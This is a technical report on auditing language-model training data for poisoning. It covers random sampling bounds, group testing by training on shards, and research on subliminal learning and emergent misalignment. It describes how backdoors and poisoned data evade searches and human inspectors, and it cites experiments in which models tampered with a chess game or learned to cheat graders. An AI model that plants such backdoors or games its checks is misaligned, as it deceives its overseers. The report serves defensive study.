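Better detectors can't remove the problem entirely. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack, a limit that NIST also describes. For example, a news agency might end every article with the same line, and a model might learn to write in the agency's style whenever it sees that line. An attacker could plant a line that works the same way, and the data alone can't show which line is malicious. Every search in this section therefore assumes something about the poison, for instance that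 it is easy to learn or that it resembles poison already found.

These searches can still make an attack harder. Tran and colleagues argued that, to avoid detection, an attacker has to stop the network from learning a recognisable signature of the poison, which restricts the design of the attack. A search also lowers the number of poisoned documents that the developer should expect to have missed. If it catches half of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant about 500, and if it catches 80%, about 1,250. Planting more documents gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake that someone notices, though automated posting makes the extra documents easy to add. Using searches with different assumptions makes evasion harder still, because one may catch a document that another misses.

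## Sampling items: what a clean sample proves

All the searches described so far rely on a guess about what the poison looks like. Random sampling needs no such guess to choose which documents to read, because nothing an attacker writes can make a document less likely to be picked. The attacker can still write poison that readers won't recognise, so the calculations below start with an inspector who never misses it and bring in mistakes later.

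### The chance of missing every poisoned document

Suppose an attacker has hidden *m* poisoned documents among *N*, and the developer picks *n* at random to read. The first poisoned document escapes if it is one of the *N* − *n* that nobody reads, which has probability (N − n)/N. It then takes up one of the unread places, so the second escapes with the slightly lower probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the exact chance that the sample contains no poison, known as the hypergeometric probability:

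P(none found) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

None of the *m* fractions is larger than the first, so the product is at most (1 − n/N)ᵐ. To be 95% confident, the developer sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/m))

For a remainder of 9.5 million documents and a threshold of 250, taken from Souly and colleagues' experiments, *n* is about 113,000, or 1.2% of the remainder. A clean sample of that size rules out 250 or more poisoned documents at 95% confidence. The exact product gives a sample size only one or two documents smaller.

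| Documents in the remainder | Sample for *m* = 250 | Sample for *m* = 100 | Sample for *m* = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.5 million | 113,000 | 280,000 | 1.32 million |
| 1 billion | 11.9 million | 29.5 million | 139 million |

At a minute per document, one person working full time would take a little under a year to read 113,000 documents and 99 years to read 11.9 million. The share of the pool that must be read depends only on *m*, which did not grow with the training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the pool.

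When *m* is large, *n* is close to 3N/m, which here is 114,000. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had a certain side effect, they take 3/*n* as the upper 95% limit on its risk. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it in the medical literature in 1975 and calls its origin unknown. The rule is slightly cautious. To put a rate below one in 1,000, the rule gives 3,000 clean results, while *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 are enough.

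The rule of three overestimates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the pool. It gives 1.425 million documents for *m* = 20, which is 8% more than necessary, and 28.5 million for *m* = 1, which is three times the size of the pool.

The developer can also spread the sample evenly across suppliers without reading more documents. Each of the 38 remaining suppliers contributed 250,000 documents. If the developer reads 2,978 random documents from each, or about 1.2%, the total is still about 113,000, and every poisoned document is as likely to be sampled as before. The bound of 250 therefore holds however the attacker divided the poison. Reading more from suspicious suppliers and fewer from trusted ones would weaken the bound, because the attacker may have used a trusted one.

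This calculation is the same even if one person wrote all 250 documents, because the remainder is fixed and only the draw is random. But the formula holds only if the developer draws individual documents rather than whole shards.

### Acceptance sampling and discarded legal documents

Manufacturers and their customers have long used the same mathematics in acceptance sampling, which Dodge described in 1943. A buyer tests part of a delivery to decide whether to accept all of it. The buyer chooses a sample size *n* and a tolerance *c*, then accepts the delivery if the sample contains at most *c* bad items. With a good plan, the buyer is unlikely to accept a bad delivery (the consumer's risk) or reject a good one (the producer's risk). *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the US military, which used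 it to check equipment, and applies it to the labels in training data.

A developer who insists on a clean sample has chosen *c* = 0. This requires the least reading to hold the consumer's risk at 5%, but the developer will sometimes reject a remainder that is good enough. If 20 poisoned documents remain, far fewer than 250, a sample of 113,000 will include at least one of them about 21% of the time. With *c* = 1, the developer must read about 179,000 documents to rule out 250 poisoned documents, but the chance of rejecting a remainder with only 20 falls to about 5%.

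Klie and colleagues also describe double sampling, in which the buyer accepts the delivery if the first sample is very good, rejects it if the sample is very bad, and draws a second sample only if the result is in between. They found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer inspections than measuring the error rate, because the buyer only has to decide whether the delivery is good enough.

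Document review in lawsuits is a closer parallel. Each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and lawyers often use software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails. To check the search, they read a random sample of what the software discarded. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The developer's problem is the same, with poisoned documents in place of relevant ones.

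The sample size commonly used in legal review is too small for the developer, though. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which measure elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of the developer's remainder is 190,000 documents. Even if all 2,399 sampled documents were clean, the remainder could still contain up to about 11,900 poisoned documents, 47 times the threshold.

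### What any audit has to do

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that making better use of the earlier searches would save the developer little reading unless the developer assumes something about the poison. They study filters, such as legal searches and programs that fetch passages for a language model, that select items for review and leave the others in an "excluded pool" that normally goes unreviewed. In the running example, the filter is the set of searches, and the excluded pool is what remains after the developer removes the flagged documents. If the searches flagged 1% of the 9.5 million documents, removing those first would reduce the sample by only 1%.

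Their first result is that labels on flagged documents can't bound the amount of poison in the rest. If the searches flag 95,000 documents, and a perfect inspector reads them all and finds no poison, the other 9.4 million could still be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. The labels would be the same in both cases, so any bound calculated from them would also be the same. To be correct in the second case, that bound must allow for 9.4 million poisoned documents, which makes it useless.

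The second case is implausible, and the developer could exclude it by assuming that the searches catch at least a certain share of any poison. But the certificate would then depend on that assumption, which the data can't confirm.

Reading documents that a filter flagged does not help bound what it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a filter that flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reading 300 of the other 70,000 and finding nothing relevant gives the same bound on what the filter missed as reading 431 from the whole collection.

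The second result sets a minimum for the amount of reading. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of certifying a remainder that contains *m* or more poisoned documents, and β the chance of failing to certify one that is completely clean. Then the average number of documents that an inspector must read in a clean remainder is at least:

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

This applies even if the inspector chooses each document in light of the previous ones, and knows the correct label of every flagged document.

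To see why, suppose an inspector reads *T* documents from a completely clean remainder and certifies it. If an attacker had poisoned *m* random documents beforehand and the inspector's *T* documents included none of them, the inspector would have seen the same documents, made the same choices and wrongly certified the remainder. Each poisoned document has a *T*/*N* chance of being read, so the chance that the inspector reads at least one is at most *mT*/*N*. If *T* is much smaller than *N*/*m*, the inspector will usually miss them all, and wrong certificates will be far more common than δ allows.

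With 9.5 million documents and *m* = 250, N/m is 38,000. If δ is 5% and the developer wants to certify every clean remainder, the minimum is 36,100 documents on average. The simple random sample of 113,000 is about three times that, so a better method could save at most about two-thirds of the reading. A company offering to certify the remainder after reading 5,000 documents must be assuming something about where the poison is or what it looks like.

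Third, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the developer to finish designing the filter before looking at the labels that will certify it. Suppose the developer reads 113,000 random documents, finds ten poisoned ones, and writes a new filter that removes every document like those ten. The sample is now clean only because the developer designed the filter to clean it, and the other 9.4 million documents may still contain other kinds of poison. The 95% figure is valid only if the filter was fixed before the developer saw the sample's labels, so it doesn't apply here.

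Even if the developer learns only whether a sample passed, that result can influence the next design. A sample used this way can still help improve the searches, but certification requires newly drawn documents.

Lewis and colleagues found a subtler form of this mistake in legal reviews. Before a review, lawyers label a random sample of relevant documents. They then review the collection until they have come across half of that sample, and conclude that they have found half of all the relevant documents. In a large collection where every document is relevant, a sample of ten would lead them to stop after finding about 45% of the documents on average. Because they check repeatedly and stop as soon as they reach half the sample, they tend to stop when luck has made the review look more complete than it is.

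### Inspectors who miss poison

A real inspector catches a poisoned document only if it is in the sample and the inspector recognises it. For an inspector with sensitivity *s*, the probability of this is sn/N. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding none of the *m* poisoned documents is at most (1 − sn/N)ᵐ, so the developer needs a sample 1/*s* times as large as a perfect inspector would need. The table shows the effect for *m* = 250.

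| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | Documents to inspect |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100% | Perfect inspector | 113,000 |
| 89% | Pictures with a trigger and a false label | 127,000 |
| 59% | Lawyers looking for relevant documents | 191,000 |
| 25% | The least successful of those lawyers | 449,000 |
| 14% | Altered pictures with correct labels | 808,000 |

The 89% and 14% come from Zeng and colleagues' study of human inspectors. That study used only pictures, so the 808,000 figure is only an illustration for text. The lawyers' results do concern text. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) collects them from earlier research. But nobody wrote the documents those lawyers reviewed to deceive the reader, so poison may be harder to recognise.

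Low sensitivity can make certification impossible. With *m* = 20 and a sensitivity of 14%, the developer would have to inspect about 9.4 million documents, nearly the whole remainder. With *m* = 250 and a sensitivity below about 1.2%, inspecting every document once is not enough.

False alarms add work too. Zeng and colleagues' inspectors wrongly flagged about 9% of clean pictures. At that rate, the developer's 113,000 documents would produce more than 10,000 false alarms. Counting them all as poison would keep the certificate valid, but the estimate would be around 870,000 poisoned documents, which is useless. So someone has to check the flagged documents again, and they may dismiss real poison. If the first reader recognises 70% of the poison and the second recognises 70% of the poison the first flagged, they catch only 49%. Grossman and Cormack make the same calculation for legal reviews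 in which lawyers read only the documents a search has found.

Knowing an inspector's average sensitivity isn't enough either. When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their method to imperfect inspectors, they assume a known minimum sensitivity for every poisoned item, and mistakes that are independent from one item to the next. Suppose an inspector always recognises 14% of the styles an attacker might use and never recognises the others. The average is still 14%, but if the attacker picks a style at random, there is an 86% chance that the inspector will find nothing, however many documents they read. The chance is higher if the attacker has already tested several styles on people.

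If the developer doesn't know the minimum, it could be zero, and a clean sample would then give no bound. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, prove a similar point about tests for whether a model has already seen its exam questions. If the model behaves the same way on questions it has seen and questions it hasn't, no number of questions will reveal the difference. They cite a study of 25 models in which such tests were right in only 201 of 335 cases. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

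Seeding the sample with test documents gives a minimum for the inspectors' sensitivity to poison that is about as easy to recognise as those documents. Suppose the inspectors recognise 50 of 100 test documents. The developer can then be 97.5% confident that their true sensitivity to such documents is at least 39.8%. This uses half of the 5% allowance for error, so the sample itself must be large enough for 97.5% confidence. Perfect inspectors would need 139,000 documents, and these inspectors need about 349,000. *SemReuse* (2026), which describes a system that audits data a program has skipped, likewise divides the total allowance before sampling begins.

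Test documents also keep inspectors alert. If 250 poisoned documents remain, only one document in 38,000 is poisoned, and a reader who has seen nothing suspicious for weeks may stop expecting to find anything. ACEDS, a professional body for legal discovery specialists, warns of a similar bias in reviewers who know that every document they see has already been judged irrelevant.

### When the sample contains poison

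Suppose a perfect inspector reads the 113,000 documents and finds one that is poisoned. The developer can still calculate a bound. It is the largest number of poisoned documents that would give a sample this good, with at most one find, at least 5% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the general rule for *k* finds:

largest M such that P(at most k found, if M are present) ≥ 0.05

| Poisoned documents found | Most that could have been present, at 95% confidence | Most that could remain after deleting the finds |
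|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 249 | 249 |
| 1 | 396 | 395 |
| 2 | 526 | 524 |

A single find is therefore enough to lose the certificate for *m* = 250. The developer can't restore it by deleting the poisoned document, because that changes nothing in the 98.8% of the remainder that nobody has read. One find in a sample of 1.2% suggests about 84 poisoned documents in total, so deleting one would leave about 83.

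Certifying the remainder despite finding a poisoned document in the sample would also make the stated confidence false. If exactly 250 poisoned documents were present, a sample of 113,000 would contain none of them 5% of the time and exactly one 15% of the time. A developer who certifies even when the sample contains one would therefore certify that remainder 20% of the time. A developer who deletes every poisoned document in the sample and always certifies the rest would do so no matter how many poisoned documents were left.

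Reading more documents after finding a poisoned one is also invalid unless the developer planned for it. A sample of 179,000 with one poisoned document would have been good enough if the developer had chosen that size and tolerance at the start. But if the developer planned to accept a clean sample of 113,000, and extends it to 179,000 only because one document was poisoned, a bad remainder gets two chances to pass. If 250 poisoned documents were present, the developer would certify the remainder 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A double sampling plan avoids this by setting both sample sizes in advance so that the two chances total at most 5%.

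A patent lawsuit between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows why deleting or handing over the items found in a sample doesn't settle what remains in the rest. Deal Genius read a sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had discarded, found two relevant ones and gave them to O2COOL. An additional search then turned up 28 more. A third search matched 50 documents, which Deal Genius refused to review. Philip Favro, the court's special master, sided with O2COOL in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, partly because of concerns about how Deal Genius had tested the discarded documents. Two in 2,397 is 0.08%, well below the 2% that lawyers might accept, but at that rate the full discarded set would contain about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 1,550. Favro notes that further searches may be justified despite a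 low rate when the discarded set is large and relevant documents are rare. The developer's remaining data is also large, and any poisoned examples in it are rare.

If the sample contains poison, the developer should treat it as a new discovery and repeat the tracing, quarantine and searches before drawing a new random sample. With a 5% risk of error each time, after five attempts on remainders that each contain 250 poisoned documents, the chance of having wrongly certified one is about 23%.

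It is safer to decide at the start how many attempts to allow. With two attempts, each with a 2.5% risk of error, the first sample needs about 139,000 documents. If it includes a poisoned document from a third supplier, the developer can set aside all 250,000 of that supplier's documents, which leaves 9.25 million. The second sample then needs about 135,000 documents, all of which must be clean.

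## Sampling or removing whole shards

Reading a few shards from beginning to end, or deleting the shards where poison turned up, doesn't certify the shards that are left, because poison often arrives in batches and one shard can hold all of it. Both methods are simpler than drawing 113,000 documents one at a time, which means opening all 950 remaining shards and reading about 119 documents from each. But reading a few complete shards is enough only if the documents were assigned to shards at random, and in that case deleting shards barely changes the share of poison in the rest.

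### Fifty shards read completely

Choosing whole groups at random and examining everything in them is called cluster sampling. Suppose the developer picks 50 of the 950 shards, and an inspector who never misses poison reads all 500,000 documents in them and finds none. If the remainder contains 250 poisoned documents and they all sit in one shard, the chance that this shard was among the 50 is 50/950, or about 5%. If each sits in a different shard, the chance of missing them all is about one in seven million. With *j* shards containing poison, the chance of missing every one is:

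P(all missed) = C(950 − j, 50) / C(950, 50)

| Shards that contain the 250 documents | Chance that 50 complete shards miss them all | Complete shards needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 903 |
| 2 | 90% | 738 |
| 10 | 58% | 245 |
| 25 (all of one supplier's) | 25% | 106 |
| 250 | 0.00001% | 10 |

The developer doesn't know which row applies and has to plan for the first, since a single upload of a few thousand documents fits inside one shard. Planning for that row means reading 903 shards, or about 9 million documents. The random sample of 113,000 individual documents gives 95% confidence whichever row applies.

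Choosing the shards more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. If the developer opens one of the 25 shards from each of the 38 suppliers, it is certain to catch a supplier that has poison in all of its shards, but has only a one-in-25 chance of catching a supplier that has poison in just one. When the developer selects shards at random, the chance of finding poison confined to one shard is at most the share of shards opened, however carefully anyone reads them.

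Survey designers measure what clustering costs with the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of items examined per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are. Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the number of independently drawn items that would be equally informative. *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds*, a study in northern Nigeria, planned for about 13 farms per district and set ρ at 0.15. That made *D* 2.8, which raised the required sample from 93 farms to 261.

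The developer reads 10,000 documents per shard, so even a tiny ρ matters. If all 250 poisoned documents are in one shard, ρ is about 0.025 and *D* is about 250. The 500,000 documents then provide only about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. For checking labels, Klie and colleagues similarly recommend sampling whole images rather than single labelled objects, because mistakes in one image may be connected. By the same reasoning, the developer has only 50 observations, one per shard.

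Vets face this problem with infected herds. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* (Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a French programme that based its search for the virus on a target share of infected animals, without considering how they clustered in herds. The programme may have missed infections between 2013 and 2015. English planners instead split the European target of 5% of all animals into 10% of the animals in half of the herds.

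Such plans have two detection limits. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* recommends testing 30 animals in each of 100 areas, which should detect the disease if it has reached at least 3% of areas and at least 10% of the animals in them. Vets can justify such limits from past outbreaks. The developer has no such history, and an attacker could poison only one shard in 950.

Cluster sampling works if the developer shuffled the pool before dividing it into shards. Each shard is then a random sample of 10,000 documents, and 12 clean shards are enough to rule out 250 poisoned documents at 95% confidence. The shuffle has to be unpredictable and come after the last point at which anyone could add poison, because an insider who later edits one stored shard could put all the poison in it.

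### Deleting the shards where poison was found

Shuffling makes shards easier to sample but much less useful to delete. If the developer had shuffled the original pool, deleting the 77 or so shards that held the 80 known poisoned documents would remove only about 1.5 of the estimated 20 missed ones, or 7.7%. Deleting any other 77 shards would remove about as many, because shuffling distributes the missed documents at random, regardless of where the known ones are.

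The developer also cannot make the pool safe by deleting shards until too little poison is left. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but to bring 250 scattered documents below that number, the developer would have to discard more than 60% of the pool. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random parts of a dataset with 50 poisoned pictures and found that removing up to half of the data had no effect on the attack.

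Deleting whole shards can work when shards are divided by supplier, as in the running example, because it then removes a source of poison. Quarantining the two suppliers' 50 shards did this. If the 80 documents had occupied only four of those shards, deleting only those four would have left 46 shards from the same two suppliers in the pool.

### Finding a bad shard by training on groups

The developer can also test a group of shards by training a small model on them, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison by reading it. If the model misbehaves when given the trigger, at least one shard in the group is poisoned.

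Dorfman introduced this approach, known as group testing, in 1943, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis. Laboratories could mix blood from many men and test it once, and a negative result would clear them all. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe how to find a bad item by repeated halving:

1. Test the whole group. If the result is negative, stop.
2. If it is positive, test half of the group.
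3. If that half is positive, keep it. If it is negative, keep the other half, which must contain the bad item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one item is left.

With 950 shards, this takes one test to detect that at least one shard is bad and at most ten more to find one. The developer then removes that shard and repeats the process until the remaining shards test negative.

No method can do much better when there are few bad shards. *T* yes-or-no tests can produce only 2ᵀ different patterns of results, and each possible set of bad shards needs its own pattern. A method that always finds *k* bad shards among *n* therefore needs at least log₂ C(n, k) tests.

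| Bad shards among 950 | Fewest tests that could guarantee finding them | Most tests that repeated halving needs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 43 | 56 |
| 25 | 164 | 276 |
| 250 | 785 | 2,751 |

Better versions of halving, which begin by dividing the shards into smaller groups, need about k log₂(n/k) tests plus a small multiple of k. Their advantage over testing every shard separately, which takes 950 tests, disappears when poison is widespread. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee fewer tests than that once about 37% of the shards are bad.

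Each of these tests is a training run, but the runs get shorter as the groups shrink. Finding one bad shard by repeatedly halving the group uses about as much training data in total as two runs on the whole remainder. Leaving out one shard at a time would take 950 runs, each on nearly all of the data.

Leaving out one supplier at a time takes less compute, requiring 38 runs. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) did this with simulated data from networks of devices in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They trained a model with and without each device's data, tested both versions on trusted data, and dropped the device if the model did better without it. In one test with 20% of the devices compromised, this raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. In another, with 10% compromised, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%.

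Those attacks were meant to lower accuracy. A backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the developer would have to compare how the models respond to the trigger. The method also assumes that compromised sources don't work together and that the trusted data is clean. A few shards that passed a search aren't safe to use as the trusted data, because Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned picture in a reference set could defeat a detector.

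Lin and colleagues designed a method for cases with several bad groups. They train many models on random selections of the data, record how strongly each model makes a known mistake, and use a regression to find the few groups whose presence makes the mistake more likely. They tested it on product reviews by 300,000 users, divided into 300 groups of 1,000, two of which contained poison. The method identified both groups with relatively few models. With 1,500 models, it also found 60% of the poisoned sources inside them, while flagging almost no clean ones. Their main experiments used between 8 and 48 times k log₂ N models, where *N* is the number of sources and *k* the number poisoned. For five bad shards among 950, that would be roughly 400 to 2,400 models.

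### Why a bad shard can pass

The halving procedure can fail on backdoors because it assumes that a single bad item makes any group test positive, while a small number of poisoned documents may have no effect. Suppose the remainder contains 250 poisoned documents, spread evenly across the shards. A model trained on all the shards has the backdoor, but one trained on half of them gets only 125 poisoned documents and may not. If that test is negative, the procedure treats the other half as the poisoned one and keeps halving it without ever testing it as a whole. Every later test is negative too, and after ten tests the procedure identifies a shard that may be clean.

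Leaving out one shard at a time fails when the dataset contains more than enough poison to create the backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and two shards contain 250 each, the backdoor still works after either shard is removed, so neither appears to be responsible.

In *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing*, Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2026) study tests that are positive only when a group contains at least *t* bad items. With carefully overlapping groups, their method finds all the bad items with high probability, sometimes with fewer tests than ordinary group testing requires. But they assume that the tester knows *t* and the number of bad items, and that no test gives a wrong result. The developer knows neither number, and training is random enough that two runs on the same shards could give different results.

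All of these tests except accuracy comparisons also require the developer to have some bad behaviour to look for. A model trained on a poisoned group passes ordinary tests that don't include the trigger, so the halving procedure stops at its first step and clears everything. If the developer knows the exact words of the trigger, searching the documents for them is much faster than training models. Group tests are therefore most useful when the developer can provoke the behaviour but can't search for its cause, for instance because the trigger is a topic or a style of writing.

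*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) describes an older method that needs no trigger. The researchers divided about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a separate model of normal traffic on each. The models then voted on every packet, and the researchers discarded the packets that too many models classified as abnormal. Intrusion detectors trained on the remaining data caught about five times as many attacks on average. The developer could similarly train one model per supplier and have the models vote on documents. But Cretu and colleagues warn that their assumptions fail when an attack runs through most of the data, and comments posted automatically across the web could reach most of the 38 suppliers. The vote would also reject harmless documents from a supplier with an unusual speciality.

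Some poison has no effect unless the model also trains on data from another shard. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples planted a backdoor only when mixed with suitable clean ones, so a shard containing just the poisoned examples could pass a test if checked alone.

Finally, a small model may not learn what a large one would. One shard holds about 12 million tokens, enough to train a model with 600,000 parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is a thousandth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, and their results support using small models only within the range they tested. A 600,000-parameter model could hardly learn to run commands on a computer, so it could not reveal a backdoor like those of Hu and colleagues. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also describes the effect of poison as scaling differently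 in different regimes, so a trend found in tiny models may not hold for large ones.

The developer can avoid some of these problems by grouping shards by supplier, which keeps one supplier's poison together and gives each model 25 times as much data. Repeatedly halving the set of 38 suppliers takes at most six tests after the first. Before relying on a negative result, the developer should put 250 test documents with a known trigger into a copy of one supplier's data and run the whole procedure on it. If the tests don't identify that supplier, they would probably have missed a real attack of the same kind.

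## When no single item looks poisoned

Searching and sampling both rely on an inspector judging one document at a time. If inspectors miss some of the poison, the developer can compensate by having them read more documents, but that doesn't help if they can't recognise any of it. Several research groups have produced training data in which every item looks harmless but the model still learns something it shouldn't.

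### Traits carried by unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, so an inspector reading the remaining data would have seen only numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on these data. The student started from the same model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

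How well this works depends on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when the researchers trained all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they left those parameters alone and trained only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that the effect comes from adapters and disappears without them, but Feng and colleagues found that training all the parameters can produce the same effect with far more data. A developer who trains every parameter therefore has some protection, but less of it as the dataset grows.

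More dangerous traits than a fondness for cats can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of questions with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

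In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. A supplier normally sends only text, but text can be enough. One student's letter counting improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on the text of answers to unrelated questions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters. Text was also enough to pass on a version of the French backdoor in an experiment with 4.5 million number lists.

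Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves owls shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction. That shift makes the model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student model learns to write the same numbers by learning nearly the same shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, the lists passed on almost none of the trait. When they added the shift without any instruction about the animal, the lists passed on the trait.

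### Does the student need the same starting model?

The same explanation suggests why the trait spreads best between copies of one model. Different models represent "owl" by different patterns of activity, so a shift that corresponds to owls in one model may not correspond to anything in another. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher if both started with the same parameters.

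Later work has weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that were related to them in different ways. They counted the students that were more likely to name their teacher's favorite animal than any of the control students, which were trained on lists from a model with no added preference.

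| How teacher and student are related | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of model | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

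The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In every row, many more students were above the controls than chance would explain. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is usually small without one.

This makes fine-tuning riskier than pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes a public model may be starting from the same model a supplier used to write training data. Pretraining starts from random parameters that no supplier has, so only the weaker kind of transfer should be possible.

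### Examples that are acceptable one at a time

Number lists are unusual training data, but ordinary text can have a similar effect. One version of this is *emergent misalignment*, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, on subjects outside the training data. The models that Reddy and colleagues studied became broadly harmful in this way after training on insecure code.

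An expert can at least recognise insecure code, but *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models trained on false facts in text that contains nothing harmful. Two programs that screen text for harm each flagged more than 75% of a set of bad medical advice and more than 97% of a set of risky financial advice. Neither flagged more than 2.25% of any set of false facts, although training on those facts misaligned the model when they were presented in one of the two ways tested.

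Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on examples that were both harmless and appropriate. One set of 1,000 examples was about farming, where choosing animals by sex is normal. After training on it, four small models gave sexist answers to between 29% and 51% of questions about people, up from at most 3.4%. Training on another set, which encouraged researchers to share their data, made the models more willing to share app users' private data. No attacker was involved, and an inspector would have been right to approve every example.

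Researchers have also got deliberately harmful data past defences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned data survived all 11 of the tested defences that check or change the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) shows that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

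### Clean data that activates the poison

In all of these cases, a developer could train a small model on the suspect data alone and look for changes in its behaviour. That test can fail too. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues on what they call homeopathic learning, poisoned examples had little or no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

The main experiment resembles Cloud and colleagues'. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German continued number lists for a user called Michael, and a filter removed anything that wasn't a list of numbers. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the same teacher model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

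The extra training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps, it still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4%. When they varied the poisoned share of a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate was zero if the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% for that mixture, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.

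The effect also appeared in experiments without number lists.

| What the researchers measured | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| German answers to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers to Michael in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers when the trigger is present | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch that the model reads as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

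For the second row, the poisoned examples were 600 requests in which Michael asked for a bird and got a real American species' name from 1838. In the 20,000 clean examples, other users got names that are still in use. Training on both made the model answer Michael's unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The 71.9% is probably too high because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century in runs with a second model, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century style.

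The third experiment used answers that cheat on a simple task, for example by stuffing a definition with keywords because the user has said it will be scored by keyword count. The trigger was an instruction, included with each example, to care only about passing the grading program. When the model was trained on these examples alone, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions with the trigger present, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate with the trigger was 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed close to the untrained model's. The answers given with the trigger present included dangerous medical advice and suggestions for crimes, neither of which was in the training data.

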